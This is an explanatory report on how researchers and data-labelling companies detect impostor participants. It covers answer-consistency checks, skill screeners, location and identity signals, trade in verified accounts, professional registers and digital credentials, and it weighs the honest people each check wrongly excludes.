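Sharpe Wessling and colleagues found impostors in their kayak study by looking for people who had changed an earlier answer to qualify. Other researchers can use the same check if they asked the question earlier, when the answer didn't affect eligibility. The check rejects few honest people if the fact rarely changes, since at most 4% of respondents changed their answers when they had nothing to gain.

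Honest people fail this check when the fact has changed between answers. A student nurse may truthfully say in June that she isn't registered and in September that she is. In the kayak study, seven people who contradicted their earlier answer said they had recently bought a kayak, and the researchers didn't count them as impostors. But none of the 96 people in the version open to everyone reported a recent purchase, so some of the seven probably hadn't bought one.

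The method's likelihood ratio is unknown, because someone who lied both times looks exactly like someone who told the truth both times.

The wording also has to stay the same. In *Activating the Annotator*, the screener and a later question agreed for 97 of 104 raters, and the seven conflicts probably came from a change of wording. The researchers used Prolific's screening questions to sort people by whether they belonged to a minority religion for the topic of religion, and by gender identity and sexual orientation for the topic of gender. Later they asked everyone about their connection to the topic, with "direct personal experience" as one possible answer. A man who left a minority religion ten years ago doesn't belong to one, but he may well have direct experience of how people treat its members.

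All 52 raters recruited for their experience reported it again. Of the 52 recruited as lacking it, seven contradicted their screener answers: 5 of 12 in the religion group, 2 of 12 in the gender group and none of the 28 in the immigration group. Carelessness or dishonesty wouldn't obviously explain why all seven were in the two groups where the questions differed. They also didn't need to claim the experience, because they had already been accepted as people without it.

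Excluding everyone with conflicting answers would have removed 7 of the 24 comparison raters in those two groups. It would have been better to ask the seven what they meant, or to count them as people with experience.

### Knowledge and careers

The company could ask about something that insiders know and outsiders don't. For example, UK hospitals use a score called NEWS2 to spot adult patients who are getting worse, and the question could be which of pulse, temperature and blood sugar isn't part of it. Most ward nurses would know that it's blood sugar. But a children's nurse might not, because the score is for adults, and a nurse who has worked in a school for 20 years might not either. An impostor could look up the answer, or guess and be right one time in three.

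Bell and Gift (2022), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, tried this approach on people who claimed to be current or former members of the US Army. They hired a well-known market research firm, which recruited through several smaller suppliers, and ran the survey in two rounds in April and May 2021. To answer one question about saluting, respondents had to know the order of Army ranks and that enlisted soldiers salute first. Former officers checked the question, and one wrote that anyone who got it wrong either wasn't reading or had never served in the military.

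The survey then asked for the respondent's highest rank, how officers were commissioned, the years and places of deployment, and the type of unit. Bell and Gift classed a career as impossible if it broke federal law or Army personnel policy. They classed a few others as highly improbable because those careers went against normal Army practice but could conceivably have happened.

| Result | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds |
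|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the saluting question | 30.6% | 62.7% | 43.3% |
| Passed, then gave an impossible career | 49.8% | 13.7% | 35.5% |
| Passed, then gave a highly improbable career | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Passed both checks | 16.3% | 21.1% | 18.2% |

Altogether, 81.8% of the responses were invalid. Using the saluting question alone, a researcher would have caught only about half of these and accepted a sample in which about two thirds of the people failed the career check.

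In Round 1, the survey ended as soon as a respondent answered the saluting question wrong. Those respondents could work out which question was the test, then come back with a different answer or tell other people. From 17 April, the share of respondents who passed the saluting question and then reported an impossible career rose from 15.4% to 65.9%. Bell and Gift suggest that people may have shared the answer, retaken the survey on other devices or used bots.

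They stopped Round 1 because they were worried about the data. In Round 2, a wrong answer about saluting still ended the survey, but not until later, so respondents couldn't easily tell which answer had disqualified them. The share who failed the saluting question doubled, and the share with impossible careers fell from 49.8% to 13.7%. The total share of invalid responses fell only slightly, from 83.7% to 78.9%. Delaying the rejection therefore doesn't seem to have kept impostors away, but most of them now failed the saluting question.

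The likelihood ratio roughly measures how much this helped. Suppose every invalid response came from an impostor and every real soldier answered the saluting question correctly. Then 63% of impostors passed the question in Round 1 and 21% in Round 2, so the question's likelihood ratio rose from about 1.6 to about 4.9. But the rounds used different suppliers, so some of the change may reflect differences between the people they recruited.

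Bell and Gift call the fraud "presumptive", and the 81.8% isn't an exact count of liars. They didn't report trying the questions on people with confirmed service records, so nobody knows how many real soldiers would misread the saluting question or click the wrong rank. They argue, reasonably, that soldiers should almost never get their own rank wrong. Honest mistakes probably explain some of a figure this high, but only a small part. Some people also seem to have answered repeatedly. Bell and Gift found at least 73 suspicious repetitions of unusual careers, in six waves over three days. The 18.2% who passed both checks may include impostors too, since someone with a brother in the Army could probably invent a possible career.

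A career check is harder to beat than a single knowledge question because the answers have to be consistent with each other. An impostor who learns the right answer about saluting still has to choose a rank, a commission and a deployment that could belong to one person. Copying a real soldier's whole career would work once, but the same career would look suspicious if it appeared repeatedly in the responses.

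Whoever writes the rules for such a check needs to know every legitimate route through the profession. The chatbot company might reject an applicant who joined the UK register in 2019 but claims 15 years as a registered nurse. The claim must be false if the applicant first qualified in 2019, but it could easily be true if they had already worked as a nurse in Manila. If the rule overlooks nurses who trained abroad, the company will exclude a large group of genuine nurses and wrongly record them as having lied.

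### Testing the skill

Researchers can test whether people have a skill by asking them to use it. After 96 of the 129 respondents sent by a professional recruitment service failed programming tests, Danilova and colleagues wrote 16 screening questions for *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2021). The questions were meant to be quick and easy for programmers but hard for other people to guess or look up. The team recommended six of them.

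Two of the six questions use a short piece of pseudocode that reverses a phrase. Pseudocode is text that looks like a computer program but isn't in any particular language. One question asks for the name of the function's input, and the other asks what the function will return. The likelihood ratios follow from the pass rates in the 2021 tests, which Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) quote in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*

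| Question | Programmers who passed | Non-programmers who passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the input called? | 100% | 13% | 7.7 |
| What does the function return? | 94% | 7% | 13.4 |

These are good scores, but ordinary non-programmers have less reason to cheat than impostors do. Danilova and colleagues therefore also paid a group of people to attack the questions, and found that people could look up the answers to several of them.

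A time limit makes it harder to look up answers. A programmer can read a pseudocode question and answer it, while an impostor has to copy it somewhere, search and make sense of the result. In *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers*, Danilova, Horstmann and colleagues (2022) addressed the problem that the most reliable questions also took the longest, and found that time limits could produce quicker questions that were still reliable.

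The limit also excludes some real programmers, such as those who read English slowly or get interrupted. Suppose 95% of programmers and 30% of impostors can answer a question with unlimited time, and a 30-second limit cuts these figures to 85% and 5%. The likelihood ratio rises from about 3 to 17, but 15% of programmers are now excluded instead of 5%. A survey that gets thousands of responses can tolerate that loss, but a study of 12 specialists may not be able to. The right limit also depends on how impostors cheat. Because AI models can now answer most of these written questions, *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* (Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends timed audio questions instead.

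Ryan and colleagues studied the honest people whom such tests exclude. Their unpaid survey on secure coding included the two pseudocode questions and two attention checks, and they threw out the 86 of 1,048 respondents who failed at least one of the four. Some of the discarded answers looked thoughtful, so the three researchers each reviewed all 86 records, considering which programming languages the person used, how much of the survey they had completed and whether their written comments were convincing. All three accepted 40 respondents as genuine, and a majority accepted another 34, for a total of 74, or 86% of those excluded.

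Some of the 74 worked in languages such as SQL or Python and might never have used code that looked like the pseudocode. Others may have been weak programmers, or in a hurry. At least one attentive person in the survey didn't understand an attention check. The researchers judged who was genuine from the answers alone, so they may have accepted a few people who write convincingly but don't program. Still, the 2021 pass rates also suggest that most of the people rejected were programmers. If 1% of the respondents weren't programmers, the question about the function's return value would have rejected about 62 programmers and 10 other people, so 86% of those it rejected would have been genuine. There were few impostors to reject because almost nobody had a reason to lie in an unpaid survey.

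Putting the 74 respondents back barely changed the survey's conclusions because the sample was so large, but they described significantly different working practices from the other respondents. Ryan and colleagues point out that weaker programmers are especially interesting in a study of secure coding because they need the most support. A screener that tests skill would exclude some of the people such a study is about.

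Project designers often make such losses worse by requiring every answer to be right. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of newcomers and experienced contributors to open-source software, required correct answers to the two pseudocode questions and two others. Those two were about lesser-known programming languages and aren't among the six questions Danilova and colleagues recommended. The survey didn't screen for open-source experience, which was sensible because doing so would have excluded the newcomers.

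Ryan and colleagues also describe a study by Reid and colleagues, who gave seven programming questions to 260 people from a recruitment platform. Only 55 got all seven right. Many of the rest probably couldn't program, but if programmers each have a 5% chance of missing any given question, independently of the others, about 30% of them will miss at least one of the seven and be wrongly turned away.

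### Combining checks

Suppose the chatbot company adds another ward question that, like the earlier one, 95% of nurses and 20% of impostors answer correctly. If passing one question has nothing to do with passing the other, the company can multiply the likelihood ratios. About 90 nurses and 8 impostors will pass both questions, and the valid share will rise from 71% to 92%.

But impostors who look up one answer will usually look up the other. If the 40 impostors who passed the earlier question found the answer online, all 40 may pass again, along with 90 nurses. The valid share will then be about 69%, slightly lower than before, because the extra question removed five nurses and no impostors. If the company multiplied the ratios anyway, it would believe that 8% of its raters were impostors when the real figure was 31%.

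The two pseudocode questions show how large this mistake can be. Multiplying their ratios gives about 103. But both questions are about the same code, and anyone who can work out what the function returns can probably also name its input. If so, 94% of programmers and 7% of non-programmers pass both, and the ratio for the pair is about 13, the same as for the harder question alone.

To combine checks correctly, the company would have to measure how well the added question separates nurses from impostors among people who passed the earlier one. If it can't measure that, it should at least choose checks that an impostor would have to beat in different ways. Bell and Gift's checks worked well together because obtaining the answer about saluting didn't help an impostor invent a career.

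People who pass several written checks can still fail an interview. Ryan and colleagues describe a study in which Ebert and colleagues interviewed eight people who had passed screening and could use only two of the interviews. In another study, Guy and colleagues held video interviews near the end with people who had already passed the other checks. They confirmed that seven participants were eligible, some of them through referrals from other participants, and found that eight were not.

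## Checking nationality, location and who is using the account

All 298 people in the chatbot company's sample said they were from the UK. The company can partly check this without asking them more questions, because opening a website, collecting a payment or uploading a passport leaves evidence that is harder to fake than an answer on a form.

Suppose 120 of the 198 impostors live abroad and the other 78 are Britons who aren't nurses. A perfect location check would remove the 120 and raise the valid share from 34% to 56%. The other 78 would still pass with genuine British passports, and only proof of profession would exclude them.

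### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where a connection appears to join the internet | Where the person is, if another computer relays the connection |
| Time zone | The clock setting on a device or in an email program | Whether the person lives there or is travelling |
| Device and browser traits | Whether the same machine has probably visited before | How many people use it |
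| Phone number | Control of a number from a particular country | Where the phone is and who is holding it |
| Payment and tax details | An account or tax record in somebody's name | Who does the work that earns the money |
| Photo identity document | The holder's name and, on a passport, citizenship | Where the holder lives, and whether the applicant is the holder |
| Live face check | That a living person who resembles the photo was at the camera | Who uses the account afterwards |

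None of these checks shows whether someone knows how people in a country live. A citizenship check would reject Imran, who went to school and works in the UK but never applied for a British passport, and accept a British citizen who has lived in Madrid since she was two. If the company needed someone to judge advice about British hospitals, it would keep the wrong person.

An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. Commercial services match these addresses to places, but not very precisely. Moss and Litman explain in *After the Bot Scare* that a service can give dozens of addresses across a wide area the same coordinates, so two strangers in one city may seem to be answering from the same spot. The address also belongs to the connection rather than the person, so if someone in Nairobi connects through a computer in Leeds, the survey will record Leeds.

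Signals can be more useful when they conflict. A company can learn little from a British network address alone, but it has reason to ask questions if the applicant's laptop clock is also three hours ahead of British time and the phone number is Kenyan. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an applicant from Leeds visiting her parents abroad.

Phone and payment checks show that a person controls a particular phone or bank account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for government services, allow applicants to prove this by returning a code sent to the phone or reporting the amount of a small deposit made to the account. The guidelines also recommend checking how long the phone or email account has existed and whether the number has recently moved to another device. For small studies, Gray and colleagues suggest paying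 with a gift card that works only in the relevant country. This makes taking part less worthwhile for people elsewhere, though it doesn't identify anybody.

NIST describes three steps for checking identity documents. The checker first collects enough information to single out one real person, then confirms that the document is genuine and its details match a reliable record. Finally, the checker confirms that the document belongs to the applicant, often by comparing faces. A stolen passport can pass the second step but should fail the third. NIST recommends collecting a name, a date of birth, an address and a government number such as a passport number. The guidelines leave each organisation to decide whether someone is suitable for its service.

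### People abroad who looked like bots

In the summer of 2018, researchers using MTurk noticed a surge of nonsensical survey answers, and many blamed bots. Moss and Litman traced some of the answers to about 60 locations with server farms, buildings full of computers that people elsewhere can connect through. They invited 560 workers who had submitted more than 80% of their tasks through server farms to take a survey that was supposedly for Americans. Over 140 replied, and Moss and Litman compared them with 100 other workers.

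Everyone in both groups passed two tests for bots, one of which was a hidden form that only a program would fill in. But most of the server-farm group failed a four-question English test that 96% of the comparison group passed. When asked to name a pictured aubergine, 89% of the server-farm group wrote "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English, while 95% of the comparison group wrote "eggplant". The server-farm group also took nearly twice as long to complete the survey. Moss and Litman suggest that people in this group found the English hard or were doing several tasks at once.

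*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026) draws on four studies over five years, covering several recruitment platforms, including MTurk and Lucid. It concludes that fraudulent users outside the United States caused most of the problems with data quality. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that 96% of the problematic respondents gave Indian-English names for pictured objects. Litman's team invited respondents whose surveys looked like a bot's work to video interviews, and found people who often spoke little English. The team also found Facebook posts offering to buy and sell MTurk worker IDs.

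Litman has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded CloudResearch, which sells tools for blocking such respondents. The interviews are still strong evidence that many supposed bots were people, but not that all of them were, since a bot wouldn't accept an invitation to a video call. The studies also ran between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents could take surveys as well as they can now.

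The evidence that the aubergine question is a good test of location is mixed. If the server-farm workers in Moss and Litman's study were all impostors, at most 11% of them wrote "eggplant", compared with 95% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 8.6. But in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, the political scientist Tim Ryan (2020) put a similar question to 28 suspicious respondents, and all of them chose "eggplant". He gave them four words to choose from, whereas Moss and Litman made people type the word. Someone posing as an American may recognise the American word in a list even if they would not think of it first. Other researchers had also used the question by then, so some workers may have learned the answer.

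In *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, O'Brochta and Parikh tested such questions on MTurk workers in India, and 26% passed. Only 3% of the workers claimed to be in the United States. The paper recommends limiting studies to workers with MTurk's "Master" status and dropping the US-only rule to encourage people to report their location honestly. A researcher who needs Americans can then exclude everyone else's answers but still has to pay for them.

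Network addresses may not identify the workers who give unusable answers. Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023), in *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, ran nearly the same survey of US-based workers four times, and the share of unusable responses rose from 2.4% in 2013 to 88.8% in 2022. They attribute the rise mainly to workers with limited English, many of whom were trying to give acceptable answers. Colleagues of theirs had recorded the network addresses behind similar answers in their own surveys before 2020. A few responses came through cloud computers or services that hide a user's location, but most came from ordinary American broadband. Some of these workers may have been abroad despite their addresses, while others may have been immigrants living in the United States who had told the truth about where they were.

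Whatever the cause, the survey's results became much less informative. The survey asked people to rate 25 statements about online content on a seven-point scale. In 2013, the statements' average ratings ranged over 4.23 points. In the uncleaned 2022 data, they ranged over only 0.65 points, and all were mildly positive. A researcher who used the raw data would have reported that Americans mildly agreed with statements they had earlier rejected. Requiring correct answers to both attention checks would still have let in 69 of the 222 bad responses.

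### Who is using the account

In account binding, an identity system links an authenticator, such as a password or a phone app, to a person's account when they sign up. This keeps strangers out, but it doesn't stop the account holder from giving their password to somebody else.

A check at sign-up therefore becomes less informative with time. If a fraction r of the accounts still with their owners changes hands each month, and none return, the share still with their owners after t months is

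b(t) = (1 − r)^t

If r is 2%, 98% of accounts are still with their original owners after a month, and about 78% after a year. The real rate may be much lower or higher, and it probably rises when an account becomes valuable. The share of labels at risk can exceed the share of accounts at risk. If 10 accounts in 100 have several users, and each of those accounts does three times as much work as each of the others, the 10 accounts produce a quarter of the labels.

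Repeating the check can restore some of this assurance. A platform can ask for a new face check at random times, or when an account logs in from an unfamiliar device. NIST requires identity services to state when users must prove their identity again, for instance when they recover a lost account. NIST's *Change Log* also lists new guidelines on session monitoring, or continuous authentication, which means watching a session for signs that the user has changed. TypingDNA's *NIST SP 800-63B-4 Introduces "Session Monitoring"*, a post promoting the company's own monitoring product, gives typing rhythm, device traits and location as examples. If these signs suggest a change of user, the service can end the session or ask the person to log in again.

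These methods work best against thieves, when the owner wants to keep other people out, as with a bank account. The owner of a rating account may want to let someone else use it, and can return for a face check and then hand the account back. It is harder for an owner to help someone else pass a check of typing rhythm, but this check can only detect a change of typist. If another person has done all the work since the first day, the system will treat that person's rhythm as normal. An unusual rhythm justifies another check but not an immediate ban, because a nurse who hurts her wrist may also type differently.

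Small studies can do something similar by hand. *Too little, too late* (2026), a study of young adults with migraine, collected basic personal details and phone numbers beforehand, then checked the details again at the start of each interview or focus group. In one group of three, two people introduced themselves in ways that didn't match their forms, and the researchers judged them to be impostors. They may not have been the people who filled in the forms, or they may have forgotten what they wrote.

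### The trade in verified accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates people who buy, sell and share accounts on AI-training platforms. Many of the advertisements for these accounts involve Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI that hires workers around the world. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Western Europe or North America can earn far more than one registered in India. To open an account, a worker supplies a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Sellers describe an account that has passed these checks as "ready to task".

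Some sellers offer the account itself. In other cases the owner keeps it and secretly hires someone abroad, known as a tasker, to do the work. The platform pays the owner, who passes on a share. One seller said his account paid $35 an hour. If the tasker gets 40% of that, they earn $14 and the owner earns $21 without doing any of the work. Both may prefer this to working honestly, so neither has a reason to report it.

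The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number. "Felix", who had a Kenyan number, began opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day. The reporters also tried to buy an account from someone called "Rehan" for $70. He took the money, asked for and received $30 more, then asked for another $50. The reporters refused and never got the account.

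In another test, they posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account owner who offered taskers 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the work with Tudor. One, Victor, said a Canadian owner already paid him 50%. Jonathan, a specialist in mathematical problems, said he had worked on an Italian account until the project ended. Both sent images as proof. Another man, Mugo, said he managed a team of taskers and had lost 40 accounts after Outlier flagged them as fraudulent.

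Most of this comes from people with something to sell, who had reason to exaggerate, and the reporters never watched a tasker use somebody else's account. The investigation is good evidence that people openly offer and seek these arrangements, but it can't show what share of Outlier's data comes from them. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which summarizes Business Insider's reporting, mentions at least 100 Facebook groups that offered AI-training accounts, some of them fake. Delivery and taxi platforms have the same problem. Fortune (2025) covered an investigation that found Facebook groups renting and selling Uber and DoorDash accounts.

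AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it monitors behaviour, looks for fraud and deactivates suspicious accounts. The identity check wouldn't detect an account owner who later hires a tasker, though the monitoring might. If what Mugo says is true, Outlier catches some people. An American student in Germany who works for the company also said that it had begun banning many more accounts.

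Victor thought accounts were suspended mostly for poor work. If he was right, the hidden workers who remain are probably the more capable ones, and their labels may be good enough for some tasks. A mathematician in Nairobi can check an algebra problem on an Italian account as well as an Italian can. But if the task is to judge whether a joke would offend Italians, the dataset will record the mathematician's guess as an Italian's opinion.

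### Combining weak signs

Many researchers never see an identity document and have to judge who participants are from behaviour and technical traces. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* describes doing this for focus groups in Jamaica and the UK. Participants had to be between 18 and 25, to have lived in one of the two countries for at least five years, and to watch food videos weekly. Those in the UK received a £30 voucher. All seven suspected impostors took part in the first two online UK groups. No group had more than seven members, so they made up at least half of the participants in those two sessions.

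The suspects knew little about British supermarkets and sent emails stamped with other time zones. They also gave vague answers, seemed distracted, asked when they would be paid, had trouble appearing or staying on camera, and drew on examples from outside the UK. The researchers based their decision on the combination of these signs, and did not exclude anyone solely for being interested in the payment or being unwilling or unable to use a camera.

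Ching and colleagues give good reasons for such caution. Genuine participants may need the money or have a poor internet connection, and some young people, especially neurodivergent ones, give brief answers or become distracted. One harmless cause can also produce several warning signs. A participant with a bad connection may turn off their camera, miss part of a question and give a vague reply, so the three signs together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

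The supermarket answers are better evidence than the time stamps, because a bad connection doesn't explain them and the five-year residence rule excluded new arrivals. The time stamps could have come from a genuine participant who was travelling. Together they are fairly strong evidence that the seven were impostors, but nobody confirmed where they lived, and the paper calls them only suspected impostors.

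The team considered discarding both sessions but wanted to keep the genuine participants' contributions. After reviewing the recordings, they removed only what the seven had said. The seven may still have influenced the remaining data, because other members of a group can respond to an impostor's remarks.

Before the remaining online UK groups, the lead researcher invited people to short one-to-one meetings, where she asked them to turn on their cameras and talk about their lives in the UK. She turned away anyone she suspected and anyone whose eligibility she couldn't verify. This was stricter than the standard the team had applied to the seven, because a genuine but hesitant person could fail to convince her. The researchers didn't record how many people they invited or excluded, so we can't tell how well the meetings worked.

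### Honest people who fail

A rule that blocks suspicious connections can exclude more honest people than impostors. Suppose a project has 1,000 genuine UK raters and 20 impostors abroad, and 5% of the genuine raters and 80% of the impostors use a service that hides their location. Blocking everyone who uses one would remove 50 genuine raters and 16 impostors. Some of the 50 may use the service for privacy or because their employer requires it. Before blocking anyone, the project could ask them to switch it off and try again, which would take most of the genuine raters a minute.

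Two nurses who live together may share a network address and a laptop, so a rule that allows one participant per device will treat the second nurse as a duplicate. The same can happen to people who work from a library or a hostel. A researcher who suspects a duplicate shouldn't assume that a shared laptop means a single person, but can ask each participant for a short call.

Face and document checks also reject genuine people. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, tested five products on 3,991 people in the United States who photographed their own identity cards and faces with their own phones. Four wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of these people, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. At those rates, the chatbot company would wrongly reject 10 to 16 of its 100 nurses with one of the four better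 products and about 53 with the worst.

One product rejected Black people and people with darker skin significantly more often than it rejected participants overall. If a project used it to verify raters from several ethnic groups, the check would change whose opinions the project collected. Fatima and colleagues tested only genuine people, so they didn't measure how many impostors each product would stop. They also left out people who gave up partway. They didn't tell participants when a check failed, so the study doesn't show how many would have passed on another attempt.

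Migrants can fail several checks at once. A Filipino nurse in Manchester may have a foreign passport, a phone number from Manila and an email account set to Philippine time, although she lives where she says. If the project requires UK residence, evidence of her address is more relevant than her passport. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review of research on survey fraud, warns that strict checks can bias a sample and wrongly flag vulnerable people or those with limited internet access.

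NIST recommends offering another route to people who can't meet the normal requirements. A trained referee can consider their case individually, for example when a recent name change means their documents don't match. Someone who knows the applicant can also vouch for their identity or circumstances. For research with young people, Ching and colleagues suggest recruiting through charities, schools and mental health services, whose staff may already know a participant who has no passport.

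## Checking a profession or degree against outside records

A perfect location check would leave the chatbot company with 178 applicants, of whom 100 are UK nurses and 78 are other Britons who claim to be nurses. To separate them, the company can ask for each applicant's registration number and look it up. The confirmation then comes from an organisation that gains nothing if the applicant gets the job.

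### Public registers

Regulators of licensed professions usually publish a list of the people they license. The UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council lets anyone search its register for free and see a nurse's name, field of nursing and registration status. The council checks nurses' qualifications before adding them to the register. At three minutes each, the company's staff could look up all 178 applicants in about nine hours.

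Suppose 95 of the 100 nurses give details that match the register, while the other five have changed their names or mistyped a number. If 8 of the 78 impostors give a real nurse's details, the company will accept 103 people, and the valid share will rise from 56% to 92%. But if more impostors learn that this works and 39 of them do it, the valid share will be only 71%.

Ennis, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Methods to Mitigate Fraud in Web-Based Surveys*, describe a register check on Australian general practitioners, practice nurses and community pharmacists. The survey team advertised a gift card worth 40 Australian dollars and soon received over 300 responses in four days from people whose names didn't match their email addresses. It then told respondents it would confirm their names by email before paying them, and compared the names and practice postcodes of those who replied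 with the national register. Of the 5,598 people who started the three surveys, 2,547 either dropped out or couldn't be matched, and 1,521 responses reached the final analysis. The 2,547 weren't all impostors, since they would include any real nurse who ignored the email or gave her home postcode.

*Enhancing Data Integrity in Online Health Surveys Through Multilayered Security Measures* (Mora Pinzon, Fernandez de Cordova and Lor, 2026) describes a similar check in the United States, for a survey of clinicians who had worked with patients with limited English. Automatic rules rejected 2,895 of the 5,886 entries, and staff rejected another 2,224 after a brief review because each showed several signs of fraud. Of the remaining 767, only 40 passed a closer review, which included searching state licensing records or the database of National Provider Identifiers, the numbers that US clinicians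 use for billing.

The researchers couldn't measure how many genuine clinicians they had turned away, because they had no independent record of who was genuine. They may have turned some away by screening for signs of fraud before looking up licences. Those signs included a shared network address and three digits in an email address, and a real nurse using a hospital connection could have had both.

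Registers also go out of date between renewals. The UK's register of doctors includes some who have no licence to practise, so a company that needs working doctors has to read the whole entry.

Coverage varies by country and occupation. Each EU member state decides which professions to regulate, according to a report published by the Council of the EU. A user can enter a profession and a country into the EU database REGPROF to get the contact details of the responsible authority, according to the UK government's guide *Recognition of UK professional qualifications in EU member states*. In the United States, the states license nurses and lawyers, so a researcher needs to know which state to search. In the UK, the law protects the title "dietitian" but lets anyone use "nutritionist", and no official register covers software developers or journalists.

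### When the licence belongs to somebody else

Suppose the company also wants a physician, and an applicant gives the name Dr Helen Marsh and a licence number. The company searches the register and finds a Dr Helen Marsh with that number, a current licence and no restrictions on her practice. This confirms that such a physician exists and may treat patients, but not that she is the applicant, since the applicant could have copied both details from the register in a minute.

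The Australian team matched names and postcodes, but both appeared in the public register, so an impostor could have copied them together. Asking for more public details won't solve this. Exchanging emails showed only that the respondent controlled the inbox they had given. The register check still made cheating more work, because each false response needed a different clinician's details.

To confirm that the applicant is Dr Marsh, the company has to contact her through a channel that the applicant didn't supply. It can get the switchboard number from her hospital's website, call and ask her whether she applied. It could also send a code to her hospital email address and ask the applicant to return it. An impostor won't have the code, because it will go to the real Dr Marsh.

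A passport and a live face check can also confirm the applicant's name, but a physician may share that name with other people. An applicant named John Smith could use his own passport and the licence number of a doctor named John Smith. The company would need to match another detail, such as date of birth, between the passport and the licence record, but public registers often leave that out. The regulator may be able to confirm it if the physician consents.

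An employer's confirmation can fail in the same way. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) describes hiring an engineer for the news organisations The Markup and CalMatters. One application had several warning signs, but Losowsky knew someone at a company on the résumé, who confirmed that the candidate had worked there and recommended him highly.

In the video interview, the candidate gave vague answers. He said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it felt freezing there that day, but the temperature was 82 degrees Fahrenheit. Losowsky then showed the contact a screenshot from the call, and the contact said it was definitely not the person the company had hired. The reference had accurately described someone else. A researcher who uses this check should ask participants' permission before sharing their faces.

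### Degrees, workplaces and publications

Many raters have no professional licence, so a project has to look for other records.

| What the project matches | Who vouches | Cost | How it goes out of date | Who may have no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, subject and year of a degree | The university | Often a fee, plus the graduate's consent | The degree lasts, but knowledge fades | Graduates of closed universities |
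| Control of a work email address | The employer that issued it | Almost nothing | It may keep working for a while after someone leaves | Retired and self-employed people |
| Name and field on publications or a researcher profile | The publisher or institution that added the item | Staff time | Old papers stay online after a career change | Most people outside research |
| Job title and dates of employment | The employer | Calls and emails | A promotion or departure can change it overnight | Freelancers and people whose employer has closed |
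| Career history on a networking site | Usually only the person | A few minutes | Whenever the person stops updating it | People who don't use the site |

A photograph of a degree certificate is weak evidence because an applicant can buy or edit one. The university has to confirm the degree from its own records. Even then, the company learns only that somebody with the applicant's name graduated, so it still has to check that the applicant is that person.

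A work email address partly does that, since an outsider can't normally read messages sent to it. Ridge, Bullock and colleagues (2023), in *‘Imposter participants’ in online qualitative research*, describe studies of National Health Service (NHS) staff that asked potential participants to verify themselves from an NHS address. Participants could then discuss the study from a personal account, which matters if they want to criticise their employer. But an NHS address only shows where someone works. Hospital accountants and porters can have one too, so the company would still need the register to learn whether someone is a nurse.

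Publication records create a similar problem with names. An applicant called Wei Zhang can point to papers by dozens of people with that name. Identifiers such as ORCID, a free number that distinguishes researchers with the same name, help show who wrote which papers. But anyone can copy an ORCID number from a paper or register a new one. Asking the applicant to sign in to the ORCID account is a better check, and so is writing to the address printed on a recent paper.

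A researcher who asks an employer to confirm a respondent's job should find the employer's contact details independently of the respondent. Several of Losowsky's suspicious applicants claimed to have worked for PixelFyre Code Labs, whose web address didn't work and which seemed to exist only on LinkedIn. A reference from such a company would be worthless, even if someone confirmed the job by phone. Gray and colleagues suggest asking health workers for the name and town of their workplace, which a researcher can then look up.

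A networking profile is useful mainly when it contradicts an applicant's other claims, which is a reason to ask questions. Losowsky found some profiles that listed different employers from the applicant's résumé, and others that were nearly empty. A profile that agrees with the résumé is much weaker evidence, because the same person usually wrote both.

### When participants can't give their names

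All these checks require a name, and some participants have good reasons to withhold theirs. Ennis and colleagues also describe a 2020 survey of Canadian abortion providers, which asked about stigma and harassment. The ethics board asked the researchers to protect respondents' identities as far as possible, so they collected no names and couldn't check anyone against a register.

They looked instead for answers that contradicted medical or regulatory rules, such as a specialist in high-risk pregnancy who claimed to be registered with the college for family physicians. To test these signs, they treated people with known or institutional email addresses as genuine and people with highly suspicious addresses as fraudulent. Checking for impossible combinations of answers caught 54.5% of the presumed frauds and flagged 0.9% of the presumed genuine respondents. Assessing the written comments caught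 92.7% of the presumed frauds and flagged none of the presumed genuine respondents.

Those rates are only as accurate as the sorting by email address, and an obvious fraud is probably easier to catch than a careful one. After removing duplicates and other unusable entries, the researchers excluded 415 of the remaining 915 respondents, using a combination of signs and manually reviewing the doubtful cases. The work was slow and complicated, and they could have settled many of the cases with the register if respondents had been able to prove they were licensed without revealing who they were.

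### Proving one fact without the rest

A digital credential can do this. It is a set of facts that an organisation has signed electronically, so anyone can check who signed it and whether somebody has altered it. If the UK's nursing regulator issued such credentials, a check could work as follows:

1. The regulator, as issuer, confirms a nurse's identity and creates a credential containing her name, date of birth, registration number and status.
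2. The nurse, as holder, stores it in an app on her phone. The credential is tied to a secret key on that phone, so a copy won't work on another device.
3. The chatbot company, as verifier, asks whether she is a registered nurse, and includes a random number that it has never used before.
4. The nurse approves the request. Her phone sends the answer and uses the secret key to sign the random number, which shows that the reply is fresh.
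5. The company checks both signatures and confirms that the regulator hasn't cancelled the credential.

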